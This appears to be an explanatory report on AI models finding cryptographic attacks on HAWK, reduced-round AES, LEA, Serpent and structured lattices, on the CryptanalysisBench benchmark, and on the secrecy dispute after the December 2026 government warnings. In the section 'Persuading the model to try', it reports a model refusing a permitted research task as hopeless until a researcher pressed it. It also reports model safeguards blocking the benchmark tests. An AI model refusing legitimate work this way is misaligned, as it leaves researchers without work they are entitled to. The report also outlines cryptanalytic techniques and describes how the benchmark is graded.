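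Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and made it public on 28 July. A cryptographer confirmed it on NIST's mailing list within about five hours, and the HAWK team withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the original post, according to Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026). WAC 8's *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), a set of slides from August, gives 29 July as the end of HAWK's candidacy. Doubling the key size would have restored the security but reduced the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. The attack does not work on Falcon, a related signature scheme that NIST is standardizing.

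Larger keys might not have been enough anyway. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack, whose running time grows only polynomially with key size if four unproved assumptions about numbers hold. In that case, doubling the key size would hardly slow an attacker down.

### A table for four rounds of AES

The AES attack improves on one that Patrick Derbez, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Jérémy Jean published in 2013. Both are meet-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker prepares a large table for the middle of the cipher, then works inwards from the plaintexts and ciphertexts and looks for a match.

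The attacker uses 256 encryptions that enter the second round with 15 bytes fixed and the remaining byte taking each of its 256 values once. Four rounds later, the attacker records one byte from each encryption, giving a list of 256 bytes. There are 2^2048 possible lists of that length, but in 2008 Hüseyin Demirci and Ali Aydın Selçuk showed that 25 bytes inside the cipher determine the list, so at most 2^200 can occur. Later researchers chose the plaintexts more cleverly and reduced the number further, to 2^88 in the version that Mythos Preview improved.

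The attacker can build this table without the key. The attacker then obtains real ciphertexts, guesses the key bytes needed to undo the outer rounds, computes the list and looks it up. The list is in the table if the guess is right, and almost never if it is wrong. In the 2013 attack there are 2^72 candidate pairs of plaintexts to test. For each pair the attacker tries 2^8 possibilities for the key bytes at the start, 2^8 for those at the end, and 2^8 for one more byte in the second-to-last round, which makes 2^96 look-ups in all. Each look-up takes about as much work as eight AES encryptions, so the total is about 2^99 encryptions.

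In 2010 Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir removed one guess from this kind of attack. They noticed that one unknown key byte near the start only changes the order of the list, so the attacker doesn't need to guess that byte if the table records how often each value occurs instead of the order. Mythos Preview found a way to do something similar at the other end.

### A fingerprint that ignores a key byte

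The remaining key byte is harder to remove because an S-box lies between it and the table. But the AES S-box has a simple algebraic structure. It replaces a byte with its reciprocal in a number system with 256 elements, then applies a fixed linear step and adds a constant. As a result, the values the attacker can calculate without the key byte equal values known from the table, multiplied by one unknown number and with another added. Mythos Preview called this link the Möbius Bridge.

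Such a change leaves some quantities the same. With ordinary numbers, multiplying the list 2, 3, 7 by 10 and adding 5 gives 25, 35, 75. The ratio (7 − 2)/(3 − 2) is 5, and so is (75 − 25)/(35 − 25). A fingerprint built from ratios like these does not depend on the unknown numbers, so the attacker no longer has to guess the key byte. The real fingerprint must also stay the same when the list is reordered, so it combines sums over all pairs of values.

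This reduces the number of look-ups by a factor of 256, from 2^96 to 2^88. But calculating each fingerprint in the straightforward way takes about 2^19 operations, which would cancel the gain. Mythos Preview found several shortcuts that reduce this work to a few hundred table look-ups. Nasr and Carlini estimate that the full attack takes between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 operations, depending on how one counts, which is 200 to 800 times fewer than before. The improvement can exceed a factor of 256 because the shortcuts also make each step faster than in the 2013 attack. When the two researchers timed the main components on a real machine and gave the older attack the same shortcuts, the new one was about 115 times faster.

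The attacker still needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts, and collecting them takes more work than the roughly 2^89 operations that follow, so the attack as a whole is no easier than before at that setting. A variant that uses less data and more memory reduces the largest of the three requirements (data, time and memory) from 2^99 to 2^96.3, a factor of about 6.5. The same trick cannot remove another byte, because the column mixing blends each remaining guessed byte with three others.

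### Persuading the model to try

At first Mythos Preview declined the AES task as hopeless. One early run ended with the explanation that it had found nothing because AES is "the most-studied block cipher in existence". The researcher replied that models tend to treat the problem as impossible and need a lot of prompting. The model then rewrote its agents' instructions and set-up to have them search for new ideas, and they found some that helped in attacking six-round AES. The researcher then asked why it did not try seven rounds.

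Over the next three days the researcher sent only three more substantive messages, none of which contained a mathematical hint. The researcher first told the model to stop looking for simple attacks, then refused to let it switch to an easier cipher, and finally encouraged it to look for hard results instead of "low hanging fruit". The model produced the Möbius Bridge after three days and spent a few more days refining the attack. It generated about a billion tokens (word fragments) in total. Two researchers then spent nearly a month checking the result.

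The idea came from a run whose instructions were to find an entirely new kind of attack on six rounds. The instructions ruled out five known families of attack as the main approach, including those that use large precomputed tables. The idea ended up improving a table attack on seven rounds.

Nasr and Carlini describe the discovery as completely autonomous. This is fair for the mathematics, but people kept the model working on the problem when it tried to stop. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* also points out that the model did not decide by itself to study AES or to publish.

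### LEA and Serpent

Anthropic also announced attacks on two less prominent ciphers, LEA and Serpent. LEA is an international standard for devices with little power or memory, and its smallest version has 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 work. Mythos Preview found a 13-round attack that needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Serpent has 32 rounds and came second to Rijndael in the AES competition. Published attacks on six rounds of Serpent needed more than 2^70 pairs and 2^90 decryptions, but the model found a practical key-recovery attack.

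Neither attack threatens the full cipher, and earlier attacks had already reached the same number of rounds. But both replace infeasible attacks with ones that anyone can run, a much larger improvement than the one for AES. In July, Anthropic was still working out details of the LEA attack, including why some keys are harder to recover and whether the attack extends to 14 rounds. The model also improved attacks on the stream cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1, each by less than a factor of ten.

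### CryptanalysisBench

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models succeed at devising attacks and how they compare, which a few successes cannot show. The benchmark, built by a group from Anthropic and several universities, has 191 tasks in two tiers, mostly drawn from four NIST competitions. Tier 1 has 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Tier 2 has 142 schemes with no known attack that is practical to run within the test, including both original schemes and versions weakened to three levels of difficulty. A separate challenge set contains reduced-round ciphers, such as seven-round AES, for which the best known attacks are impossible to run.

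The model receives a scheme's source code and documentation. A separate program holds the secret key and answers only the queries that the attack model allows. The model must submit a script that wins against this program, for example by recovering the key or forging a message. The graders then run the script again with fresh secrets. For tasks where a random guess is right half the time, the script must win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which guessing would achieve about once in 800 tries.

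This kind of grading needs no human judgement, but it gives credit only for attacks that run to completion, so Mythos Preview's attack on seven-round AES would not earn a point.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved in at least one of two runs. The models had two hours per run, except in the last row, where Mythos 5 had sixteen.

| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2, full strength | Tier 2, hard | Tier 2, medium | Tier 2, easy |
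|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3 | 4.4 | 8.5 | 9.3 | 14.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 13.6 | 22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5 | 7.4 | 8.5 | 11.4 | 19.3 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7 | 8.9 | 16.9 | 23.6 | 35.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5, 16 hours | 95.9 | 15.6 | 22.5 | 30.7 | 48.6 |

Models have improved quickly on the 49 Tier 1 tasks. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved nine, Opus 4.6 solved 30 and Mythos 5 solved 42. With sixteen hours, Mythos 5 solved 47, including SIKE, a scheme that had reached the fourth round of NIST's main post-quantum competition before researchers broke it. Mythos 5 spent most of the extra time writing and running attacks. In about 49 of the 57 Tier 2 tasks that it solved only with more time, it had already found the weakness in the shorter run. The scores date from July 2026, and the safeguards of GPT-5.6 and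 Claude Fable 5 blocked the tests, so the table probably understates what the newest models can do.

In the two-hour runs, the five models together broke 14 full-strength schemes, but only two of these attacks, on SpoC and KINDI, exploited a flaw in the design. Ten others exploited bugs in the reference code and two exploited gaps in the written specification, so the full-strength column is less alarming than it looks.

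SpoC is an encryption scheme from NIST's lightweight competition. It normally scrambles its internal state before processing a message, but one version skips this step if there is nothing to process. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found that two queries, one with an empty message and one with a single block, reveal the whole state after a single scrambling. An attacker can reverse this scrambling and read the 128-bit key.

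The designers of KINDI, a post-quantum key-exchange candidate, left out a standard safeguard in which the receiver re-encrypts the decrypted result and compares it with the ciphertext that arrived. Their proof that the scheme was secure without this safeguard relied on the claim that only one ciphertext can lead to a given shared key. Mythos 5 found that slightly altered ciphertexts can lead to the same shared key, and used the receiver's reactions to them to recover the private key. As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had reported either flaw before.

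A model might solve Tier 1 tasks by remembering published attacks. To test this, the group used AIMer, a Korean signature scheme whose core function researchers broke in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. The published attack recovers a secret from as few as 11 outputs of that function, each computed with a different public value. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 found a simpler attack that works with 25 outputs, using a trick that is not in the published paper, but every model failed with 15 or 11. So the models can find attacks they have not seen, but here they missed the experts' deeper idea.

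### Two readings of the results

The cryptographer Matthew Green assessed the HAWK and AES attacks on the blog Cryptography Engineering the day after they appeared. Green considered the HAWK attack the important result because the scheme had a real chance of becoming a standard. Green was worried because the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It combined well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, which is work that suits AI. Green called the AES attack a small increment and questioned whether its theoretical improvement would produce a speedup in practice.

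Anthropic calls both results "substantial research advances" and says that Claude can do cryptographic research "at the level of top experts". It also stresses that neither result affects any system in use, and that NIST's process is meant to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's assessment and Green's mostly agree on HAWK. On AES, the paper's figures support Green, because the number of chosen plaintexts is still the bottleneck, although the timings suggest that the speedup is real. The comparison with top experts fits the HAWK result better than the AIMer test, but the models in that test had only hours to work, rather than days and $100,000.

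Green and Anthropic also expect further discoveries in somewhat different areas. Green thinks symmetric ciphers are too messy for extra intelligence alone to break, and expects more in public-key cryptography, which depends on a handful of neatly structured problems that too few people have studied. Anthropic expects to find weaknesses in ciphers that have received too little scrutiny. The results so far fit both expectations. HAWK dates only from 2022, and among the ciphers, the largest improvements were for LEA and Serpent, which cryptanalysts have studied far less than AES.

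## AI findings that affect standards and systems in use

HAWK was only a candidate when Anthropic published the attack on it, so nobody had to replace anything. Later in 2026, AI findings concerned cryptography already in use. On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's post-quantum standards for key exchange and signatures. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic used unreleased Claude models for the work. Two days later, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. Anyone can check the lattice papers, but the companies and the agencies have kept the other findings secret.

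### Structured and unstructured lattices

In learning with errors (LWE), every equation has its own list of coefficients. An unstructured scheme draws each list independently, so 512 equations in 512 unknowns need 512 × 512 = 262,144 random numbers. A structured scheme draws one list and derives others from it. It makes each new list by shifting the previous one a place to the right and moving the last entry to the front with its sign reversed. With four unknowns, the list (3, 1, 4, 2) gives (−2, 3, 1, 4), then (−4, −2, 3, 1), then (−1, −4, −2, 3).

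The number of entries in such a list is the degree n. A larger scheme arranges several of these square blocks in a grid, and the number of blocks along each side is the rank k. The smallest version of ML-KEM has n = 256 and k = 2, so it needs only 4 × 256 = 1,024 random numbers for its 512 unknowns. The block structure also makes computation faster. Lattices built from such blocks are called module lattices, and the shifting rule comes from arithmetic in a power-of-two cyclotomic ring.

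An attacker might also exploit the pattern in a structured lattice. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the most practical attacks essentially treat such a lattice as a generic one. But Anthropic's main paper presents a quantum algorithm that uses the structure, as the attack on HAWK does.

The paper's title leaked before the paper came out. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, had posted a hash of the title so that he could later prove he had known it. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that Michael DeBono then used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash. The guessing worked because Hoskinson had hashed the title without adding a long random string to it.

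### An attack that wins only at enormous sizes

Anthropic shared its results on 16 November with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) puts the attack's running time at

n^(poly(k) log n),

where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank. For a fixed rank, this is "quasi-polynomial" in n, meaning that it grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential.

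Such a formula describes how the number of steps grows as n increases without limit. It does not give the number of steps at any particular size, because a large constant in the exponent can outweigh the slower growth. Suppose an older attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and a newer one takes 2^(16 × (log₂ n)²). These formulas are invented, but they behave in the same general way as the real ones.

| Degree n | Older attack | Newer attack |
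|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,024 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^1,600 |
| 8,192 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,704 |
| 65,536 | 2^32,768 | 2^4,096 |

The newer attack is useless at n = 256. At n = 65,536 it is far better than the older attack, but no conceivable computer could run either one at that size. The newer attack would matter in practice only if someone greatly reduced the constant 16.

CIRG estimates that the real attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations (about 10^301) against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, even under assumptions that favour the attacker. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, joked in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that running it would take a quantum computer noticeably larger than the universe. The smallest ML-KEM aims for about the strength of AES-128, so improvements would have to cut the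 exponent by more than 850 before the new attack matched older ones. The estimate is provisional because CIRG used AI models to optimise the attack and count the operations, but the gap leaves plenty of room for error.

The two standards also keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising the rank k, which is 2, 3 or 4 in the three versions of ML-KEM. This works against the attack, because with n fixed its cost is exponential in a polynomial in k. Aaronson considers this dependence on k the most important new information in the paper, because the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve it. FN-DSA, the standard that NIST is preparing from Falcon, does raise n, from 512 to 1,024, but according to Ryan these values are also much smaller than the attack requires.

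Anthropic agrees that the attack is impractical against the standards, but says the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices. CIRG expects improvements soon and says the open question is whether they will make real keys easier to break. Cryptographers had assumed that the lattices' structure gave a quantum attacker no such advantage. That assumption is now known to be false for very large n, but it is unknown whether it also fails at n = 256.

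### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

CIRG also mentions a separate line of attack on structured lattices, which follows from OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis was about the satisfiability problem that SAT solvers work on, limited to clauses with at most three conditions. Trying every setting of N true-or-false variables takes 2^N steps. Cleverer methods reduce the exponent to a fraction of N, but the hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cN) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero.

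To refute the hypothesis, an algorithm only has to beat every such bound once N is large enough. An algorithm that took 2^(N/log₂ N) steps would do this, but it could still need about 2^50,000 steps for a million variables. The refutation therefore does not make satisfiability easy to solve.

CIRG describes the resulting attacks on structured lattices as "slightly subexponential". They run on ordinary computers, so a practical version would be more urgent than a quantum attack. CIRG does not say how much computation they would need at real key sizes, and it still recommends the NIST standards. Designers often estimate the strength of large keys by extrapolating from smaller ones, assuming that the work needed to break a key grows exponentially with its size. If the work grows more slowly, this method overstates the strength of large enough keys, although "slightly" may mean that the error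 is negligible for the keys people use.

### The case for unstructured lattices

The rest of Anthropic's lattice research is more reassuring. Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better quantum attack on mainstream unstructured schemes, and no better classical attack on mainstream lattice schemes, structured or unstructured. Some of its other results strengthen the theoretical foundation for unstructured lattices. CIRG considers all this meaningful evidence that mainstream unstructured schemes can resist quantum computers.

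The theoretical results are firmer evidence than the failed searches, because other mathematicians can check them. For the failed searches, CIRG asks AI labs to report what they tried, which systems they could not break and how much effort they spent on each. Unstructured schemes also have a practical drawback, since they need the large tables of random numbers that structured schemes were designed to avoid.

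### Advice for people who use the standards

CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography. A quantum computer would need far fewer resources to break RSA or elliptic curves than to run the new lattice attack, so delaying would prolong reliance on the weaker systems. Ryan, writing for the security firm Trail of Bits, advised organisations that already use ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while rushing to change keys is more dangerous than the attack. Most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM, and the messaging services Signal and iMessage use it.

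CIRG suggests that anyone adopting the standards choose the highest security level their application can support. It also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics. In a hybrid key exchange, two computers run both schemes and hash the two secrets together to make one key, so an attacker who breaks only one scheme still lacks the other secret. Many existing hybrids pair ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve exchange. This helps if someone finds a classical attack on ML-KEM, but a quantum computer able to run the lattice attack could also break the elliptic curve. Protecting against that requires a second post-quantum scheme that does not rely on structured lattices.

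CIRG also advises designing systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly, and standardising a wider range of public-key schemes, even if some are less efficient. NIST's two main standards rely on closely related problems, so a single advance could weaken both. Replacing ML-KEM would be much harder than dropping HAWK unless systems were designed from the start to allow the change.

### The warning of 2 December

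On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the agency's statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. The agency called this, alongside quantum computing, "a significant threat".

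The same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

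They are compatible if they refer to different periods. The NSA also warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data, hoping to decrypt it later. Bellovin points out that the agency has secrets to protect for 75 years or more, while most people would not mind if someone read their shopping history in 75 years. So an attack that nobody can run today could still matter a great deal to the NSA.

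The accompanying guidance tells operators to list the public-key algorithms they use, deal with equipment they cannot update and remove several methods that the government has not approved for these systems. Some of those methods are common in websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies. But the NSA does not say anyone has broken or weakened them, and it left its approval of the lattice standards unchanged (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA also had an ordinary reason for urgency, because new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

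Eight companies backed the government's call that day: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Their two-sentence statement gave no date or algorithm. Reviery's *One December week of post-quantum statements, and what they leave out* (2026) counts nine signatories, including Meta.

NIST (2026) responded on 3 December with its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*. It said that it had assessed the results reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It asked organisations to speed up their plans, starting with high-risk and critical systems. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) observes that this assessment seems to cover only the published lattice work, not the private disclosures.

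Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which the NSA had briefed, was the first to confirm publicly that the secret findings were a separate matter, telling the *Financial Times* that the discovery concerned other algorithms in current use. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as calling the discovery new and valid but saying it posed no immediate threat. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, recommended "a measured approach" to migration for most users.

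### What the labs disclosed

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in their *Joint statement on recent advances in cryptography* that the government had been referring to their findings. They answered only some of the obvious questions.

| Question | What the two labs disclosed |
|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Researchers at each lab, separately, while testing unreleased models |
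| When? | "In recent months"; exact dates withheld |
| Where are the weaknesses? | In the underlying mathematics, where they have always existed |
| Which algorithms do they affect? | Withheld |
| How much easier do attacks become? | Withheld |
| How do the attacks work? | Withheld |
| Did both labs find the same weakness? | Not stated |
| Do the findings affect NIST's post-quantum standards? | No |
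| Do they have any connection with the lattice papers? | No |
| Are they an immediate threat to the public? | No |

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, stresses that outsiders cannot tell whether the findings only weaken some mathematical assumptions or completely break the affected standards. The labs seem to take the findings seriously, since both have moved up their switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. This would be an expensive response to a purely academic result, but it does not show how strong the attacks are.

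### The dispute over secrecy

One reason to keep the findings secret is that a flaw in the mathematics cannot be patched quickly. Organisations have to replace the whole scheme in every program, certificate and device, which can take years, and anyone could use a published attack in the meantime. The labs have therefore restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

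It is uncertain how long secrecy can protect anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves point out that labs outside the United States are also doing research. Even when an announcement of a weakness doesn't name the scheme, rivals learn from it that a search of widely used schemes can succeed. That knowledge can encourage them to try, whereas the belief that AES was hopeless had nearly kept Claude Mythos Preview from trying.

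Critics object that the public can't check the claims or plan around them. Soghoian reports that academic cryptographers have said little about the undisclosed research, and understands that those who know the details have promised secrecy and risk losing access to information if they speak. Rumours have spread instead, and Soghoian fears that panic will lead to a hurried migration that costs more and takes important systems offline. The NSA's advice surprised Schneier because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. If organisations knew which of their current schemes were weak, and how weak, they could weigh that danger against the risks of moving quickly to newer ones.

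Secrecy also concentrates knowledge. The Rupture Brief argues that two AI labs and the officials they consult are coming to hold private knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails. The NSA, one of the agencies involved, breaks codes as well as protecting them. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to weigh secrecy against public safety, but Soghoian considers the process biased. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer.

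On 6 December, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering rules for AI work on cryptography, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work, according to Constantin's (2026) summary, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*. Two days later, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause. Other possible rules would make it harder for commercial users to find cryptographic weaknesses with AI. Such limits could also hinder defenders, because auditors and library maintainers use the same models to find flaws before attackers do.

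*AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry figures and independent experts believe controls on research would harm national security. Anthropic and OpenAI cite Shafi Goldwasser's similar view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. These arguments support continuing to search for weaknesses, but they do not settle how much to publish, because a lab can keep searching and still withhold the details of what it finds.

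Outside experts can review results before publication, as CIRG's members did with the lattice papers. They had two weeks with the results, so when the papers appeared they could immediately explain why nobody needed to abandon ML-KEM. Nobody outside the labs and the governments they have briefed has published a comparable assessment of the secret findings. Soghoian wants cryptographers to be briefed and allowed to speak, and he wants NIST rather than the NSA to speak for the government. Independent experts could then publish an estimate of how urgent the problem is without describing the attack. A lab could in principle also prove that it has an attack without revealing it.

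## How far an AI's verdict on a cipher can be trusted

Anyone can check a recovered key, whether a person, a neural network or a language model devised the attack. A search that finds nothing doesn't show that the cipher is sound, because the search may have missed a weakness. A solver that finishes its search does prove something, but only about the patterns in its model. Fluri and colleagues face this problem with the 142 schemes in Tier 2 of CryptanalysisBench. Some of them may have no practical weakness, so nobody can tell when the models have found every weakness.

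### What a clean result is worth

Suppose 10 percent of schemes of a certain kind are weak, and a tool finds the weakness in 30 percent of the weak ones and raises no false alarms, because someone runs every attack it proposes. Of 1,000 such schemes, 100 are weak. The tool catches 30 of them and reports nothing on the other 70 or on the 900 sound schemes. A scheme with a clean result is therefore weak with probability 70/970, or 7.2 percent, which is not much lower than the 10 percent before the search. If the tool found 90 percent of the weak schemes, it would miss only 10, and the probability would fall to 10/910, or 1.1 percent.

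In general, a clean result multiplies the odds of a weakness by 1 − d, where d is the detection rate. The remaining chance of a weakness also depends on how likely one was before the test. If half of all new designs of some type are weak, a clean result from the tool with a 30 percent detection rate still leaves a 41 percent chance of weakness.

A second tool helps only if it finds weaknesses that the first one misses. In two-hour runs, the five models in CryptanalysisBench failed on 17, 13, 12, 12 and 7 of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks. If these failures were independent, the expected number of schemes missed by all five models would be 0.04, but all five missed the same three. Clean results from five models are therefore worth much less than clean results from five independent searches.

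### Why the detection rate is hard to know

Measuring the detection rate on unbroken schemes would require knowing which of them are weak, so benchmarks of broken schemes are the usual substitute. With the same 10 percent starting chance of weakness, a clean result would lower that chance to 3.7 percent at the models' lowest two-hour score (65 percent) and to 1.6 percent at their highest (86 percent). At Claude Mythos 5's sixteen-hour score of 96 percent, it would lower the chance to 0.5 percent.

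Those figures are probably too optimistic for a scheme that experts have failed to break. People had already found the weaknesses in the benchmark, most of them early in a competition. All five models solved 24 of the tasks, and in each of these the weakness was apparent from the source code alone. About a fifth of each model's successes exploited bugs in the reference code, so Mythos 5 demonstrated a design flaw in only about 33 of the 49 schemes. (It may have been able to find more, since a run needs only one successful attack.)

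The models had also read about many of these schemes in training. Mythos 5 named the exploitable difference in FEAL-4, a textbook example of a weak cipher, before writing any code. While working on another scheme, TRIAD, it noted that known attacks existed but that it had to "work from first principles". Fluri and colleagues could not fully determine from such records what the models had remembered and what they had discovered.

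In other respects the benchmark understates what the models can do. On most unsolved tasks, the model had found the right weakness before it ran out of time. When the group supplied the published attack, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 36 to 45, mainly because the paper led it to an easier target.

A single run is also a noisy measurement. In the AIMer test, Mythos 5 succeeded with 25 outputs but failed when it could request about 256, although it could have ignored the extra ones. Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern, and in one run it recalled published complexity figures and abandoned an approach that worked for another model. When Mythos 5 had sixteen hours instead of two, it failed 12 Tier 2 tasks that it had solved in the shorter runs.

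### False alarms in neural cryptanalysis

A language model may produce a convincing argument with a hidden mistake. A network trained on cipher data produces an accuracy figure, which can be misleading even if the researcher calculated it correctly. Gerault and colleagues found severe methodological problems in several peer-reviewed papers on neural distinguishers.

One problem is overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and learns nothing that applies to new ones. One paper claimed a seven-round distinguisher for TweGIFT-128, a variant of the cipher GIFT, because the network was right on 64.87 percent of its training data. It scored 50.02 percent on new data. The test used about 100,000 pairs, for which guessing has a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points, so the result was indistinguishable from chance. In another paper, a network trained to identify which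 of four differences the plaintexts had scored 92 percent in training and 25 percent in testing, which is what guessing would achieve.

Small tests can also make a chance result look like a discovery. A quantum neural network scored 53 percent on five-round SPECK32/64 in a test of only 1,000 samples. Guessing would do that well about once in 35 attempts, and a team that tried 20 variants on random noise would have a 44 percent chance of seeing at least one such score.

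A network can score well on a large test without learning anything about the cipher. If the program that prepares the data gives the "real" examples some trait that the "random" ones lack, the network can use that trait to tell them apart. The label also leaks if the same ciphertext pair appears in both the training and the test data. Some researchers make extra training examples by drawing repeatedly from one pool of pairs, which is safe only if they set the test pairs aside first. A good control replaces the cipher with a random permutation and leaves everything else unchanged. If accuracy stays above 50 percent, the experiment has a leak.

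Such a control would be a sensible first response to the boldest claim in the review, that a network can recognise the output of all 28 rounds of GIFT-64 with 96 percent accuracy. The next best network covers six rounds. The paper that makes this claim also reports 100 percent accuracy on the full version of another cipher, PRIDE. Gerault and colleagues say that such claims need extraordinary evidence, which the paper does not provide.

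Comparisons with a weak baseline can mislead too. One paper reported that a design called DenseNet beat Gohr's network at seven rounds of SPECK32/64, with 53.1 percent accuracy. Gohr's network reaches 61.6 percent when it has enough training data. In the comparison, both networks had far less data and overfitted heavily.

Some ciphers are so easy to break that an AI's success against them shows little. One group tested key recovery on simplified versions of DES, AES and SPECK. Simplified DES, a teaching cipher, has a 10-bit key, so a program can try all 1,024 keys almost instantly. The review classifies this work under historic or toy ciphers, but elsewhere it calls the three targets "lightweight block ciphers", a term that normally refers to real designs.

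Scores from networks that receive several pairs at once also need care. At eight rounds of SPECK32/64, the highest accuracy in the review is 93.9 percent, from a network that receives 32 pairs (64 ciphertexts) at once. The accuracy for single pairs is 51.4 percent. If no method can do better than that on one pair, the extra data can explain only part of the increase. The distributions of real and random pairs would then overlap by 97.2 percent. The probability that all 32 pairs come from this overlap is 0.972^32, or about 40 percent, and in that case the network can only guess. Its accuracy can therefore be at most 60 + 20 = 80 percent. A majority vote over 32 separate verdicts would reach only about 56 percent.

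The review does not dispute the 93.9 percent figure, but extra data alone cannot explain it. Either the single-pair networks miss a lot, or the pairs in each example have something else in common, such as a shared key, or the experiment has a flaw.

### Checking a claimed attack

The strongest check is to run the whole attack against fresh keys that the attacking program cannot access. When that would take too long, a scaled-down run can show whether the steps work together, and a machine-checked proof can rule out errors in part of the argument. Expert review depends more than the other checks on the reviewers' skill, but only a person can judge whether the tests and theorems match the claim.

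The attack on HAWK was easy to check because it runs to completion on the weakened HAWK-256, which shows that the method works. The estimates for the full-size versions still depend on calculation.

Nobody can run the attack on seven-round AES. The model produced the main idea in tens of hours, while Nasr and Carlini spent hundreds of hours over nearly a month checking it with a combination of partial tests.

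| Check | Result | What remained untested |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attack on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key | Recovered 8 of 8 keys | Behaviour at full size |
| Real seven-round AES-128, with two steps skipped | Recovered 50 of 50 keys | Finding the right plaintext pair; searching the full table |
| All 2^32 guesses for four key bytes | Only the correct guess matched | Other keys and the full table |
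| Theorem checked by computer | Bounds accidental matches for random data | The shortened fingerprint that the attack uses |

The miniature cipher uses a two-by-two grid of 6-bit cells, while AES uses a four-by-four grid of bytes. Trying all 2^24 keys would be faster than the attack, whose table alone has about 2^36 entries, but the exercise showed that all the parts work together. In the full-size test, the researchers gave the program the rare plaintext pair that a real attacker would have to find, and the table entry it needed, mixed with decoys.

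Scaled-down tests can mislead, because removing rounds can change a problem completely. According to Fluri and colleagues, the best attacks on five, six and seven rounds of AES take roughly 2^16, 2^40 and 2^100 operations. A careless reduction can also create a weakness that the full scheme lacks. They used a language model to propose weakened versions of most Tier 2 schemes, and one change made the hash function Twister ignore the last parts of a message. Each model tested solved eight or nine tasks because of mistakes like this.

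Measurements also exposed a defect in the AES work. The model's first fingerprint should have been almost as unpredictable as 12 random bytes. Nasr and Carlini generated three billion fingerprints and counted how many pairs matched in their first seven bytes. For one of the fingerprint's two variants, they should have found about 64 such pairs, but they found about 130,000 because the first six bytes almost determined the seventh. That variant carried an estimated 85 bits of information, but the attack needed about 91. This was one reason the final attack uses a different fingerprint.

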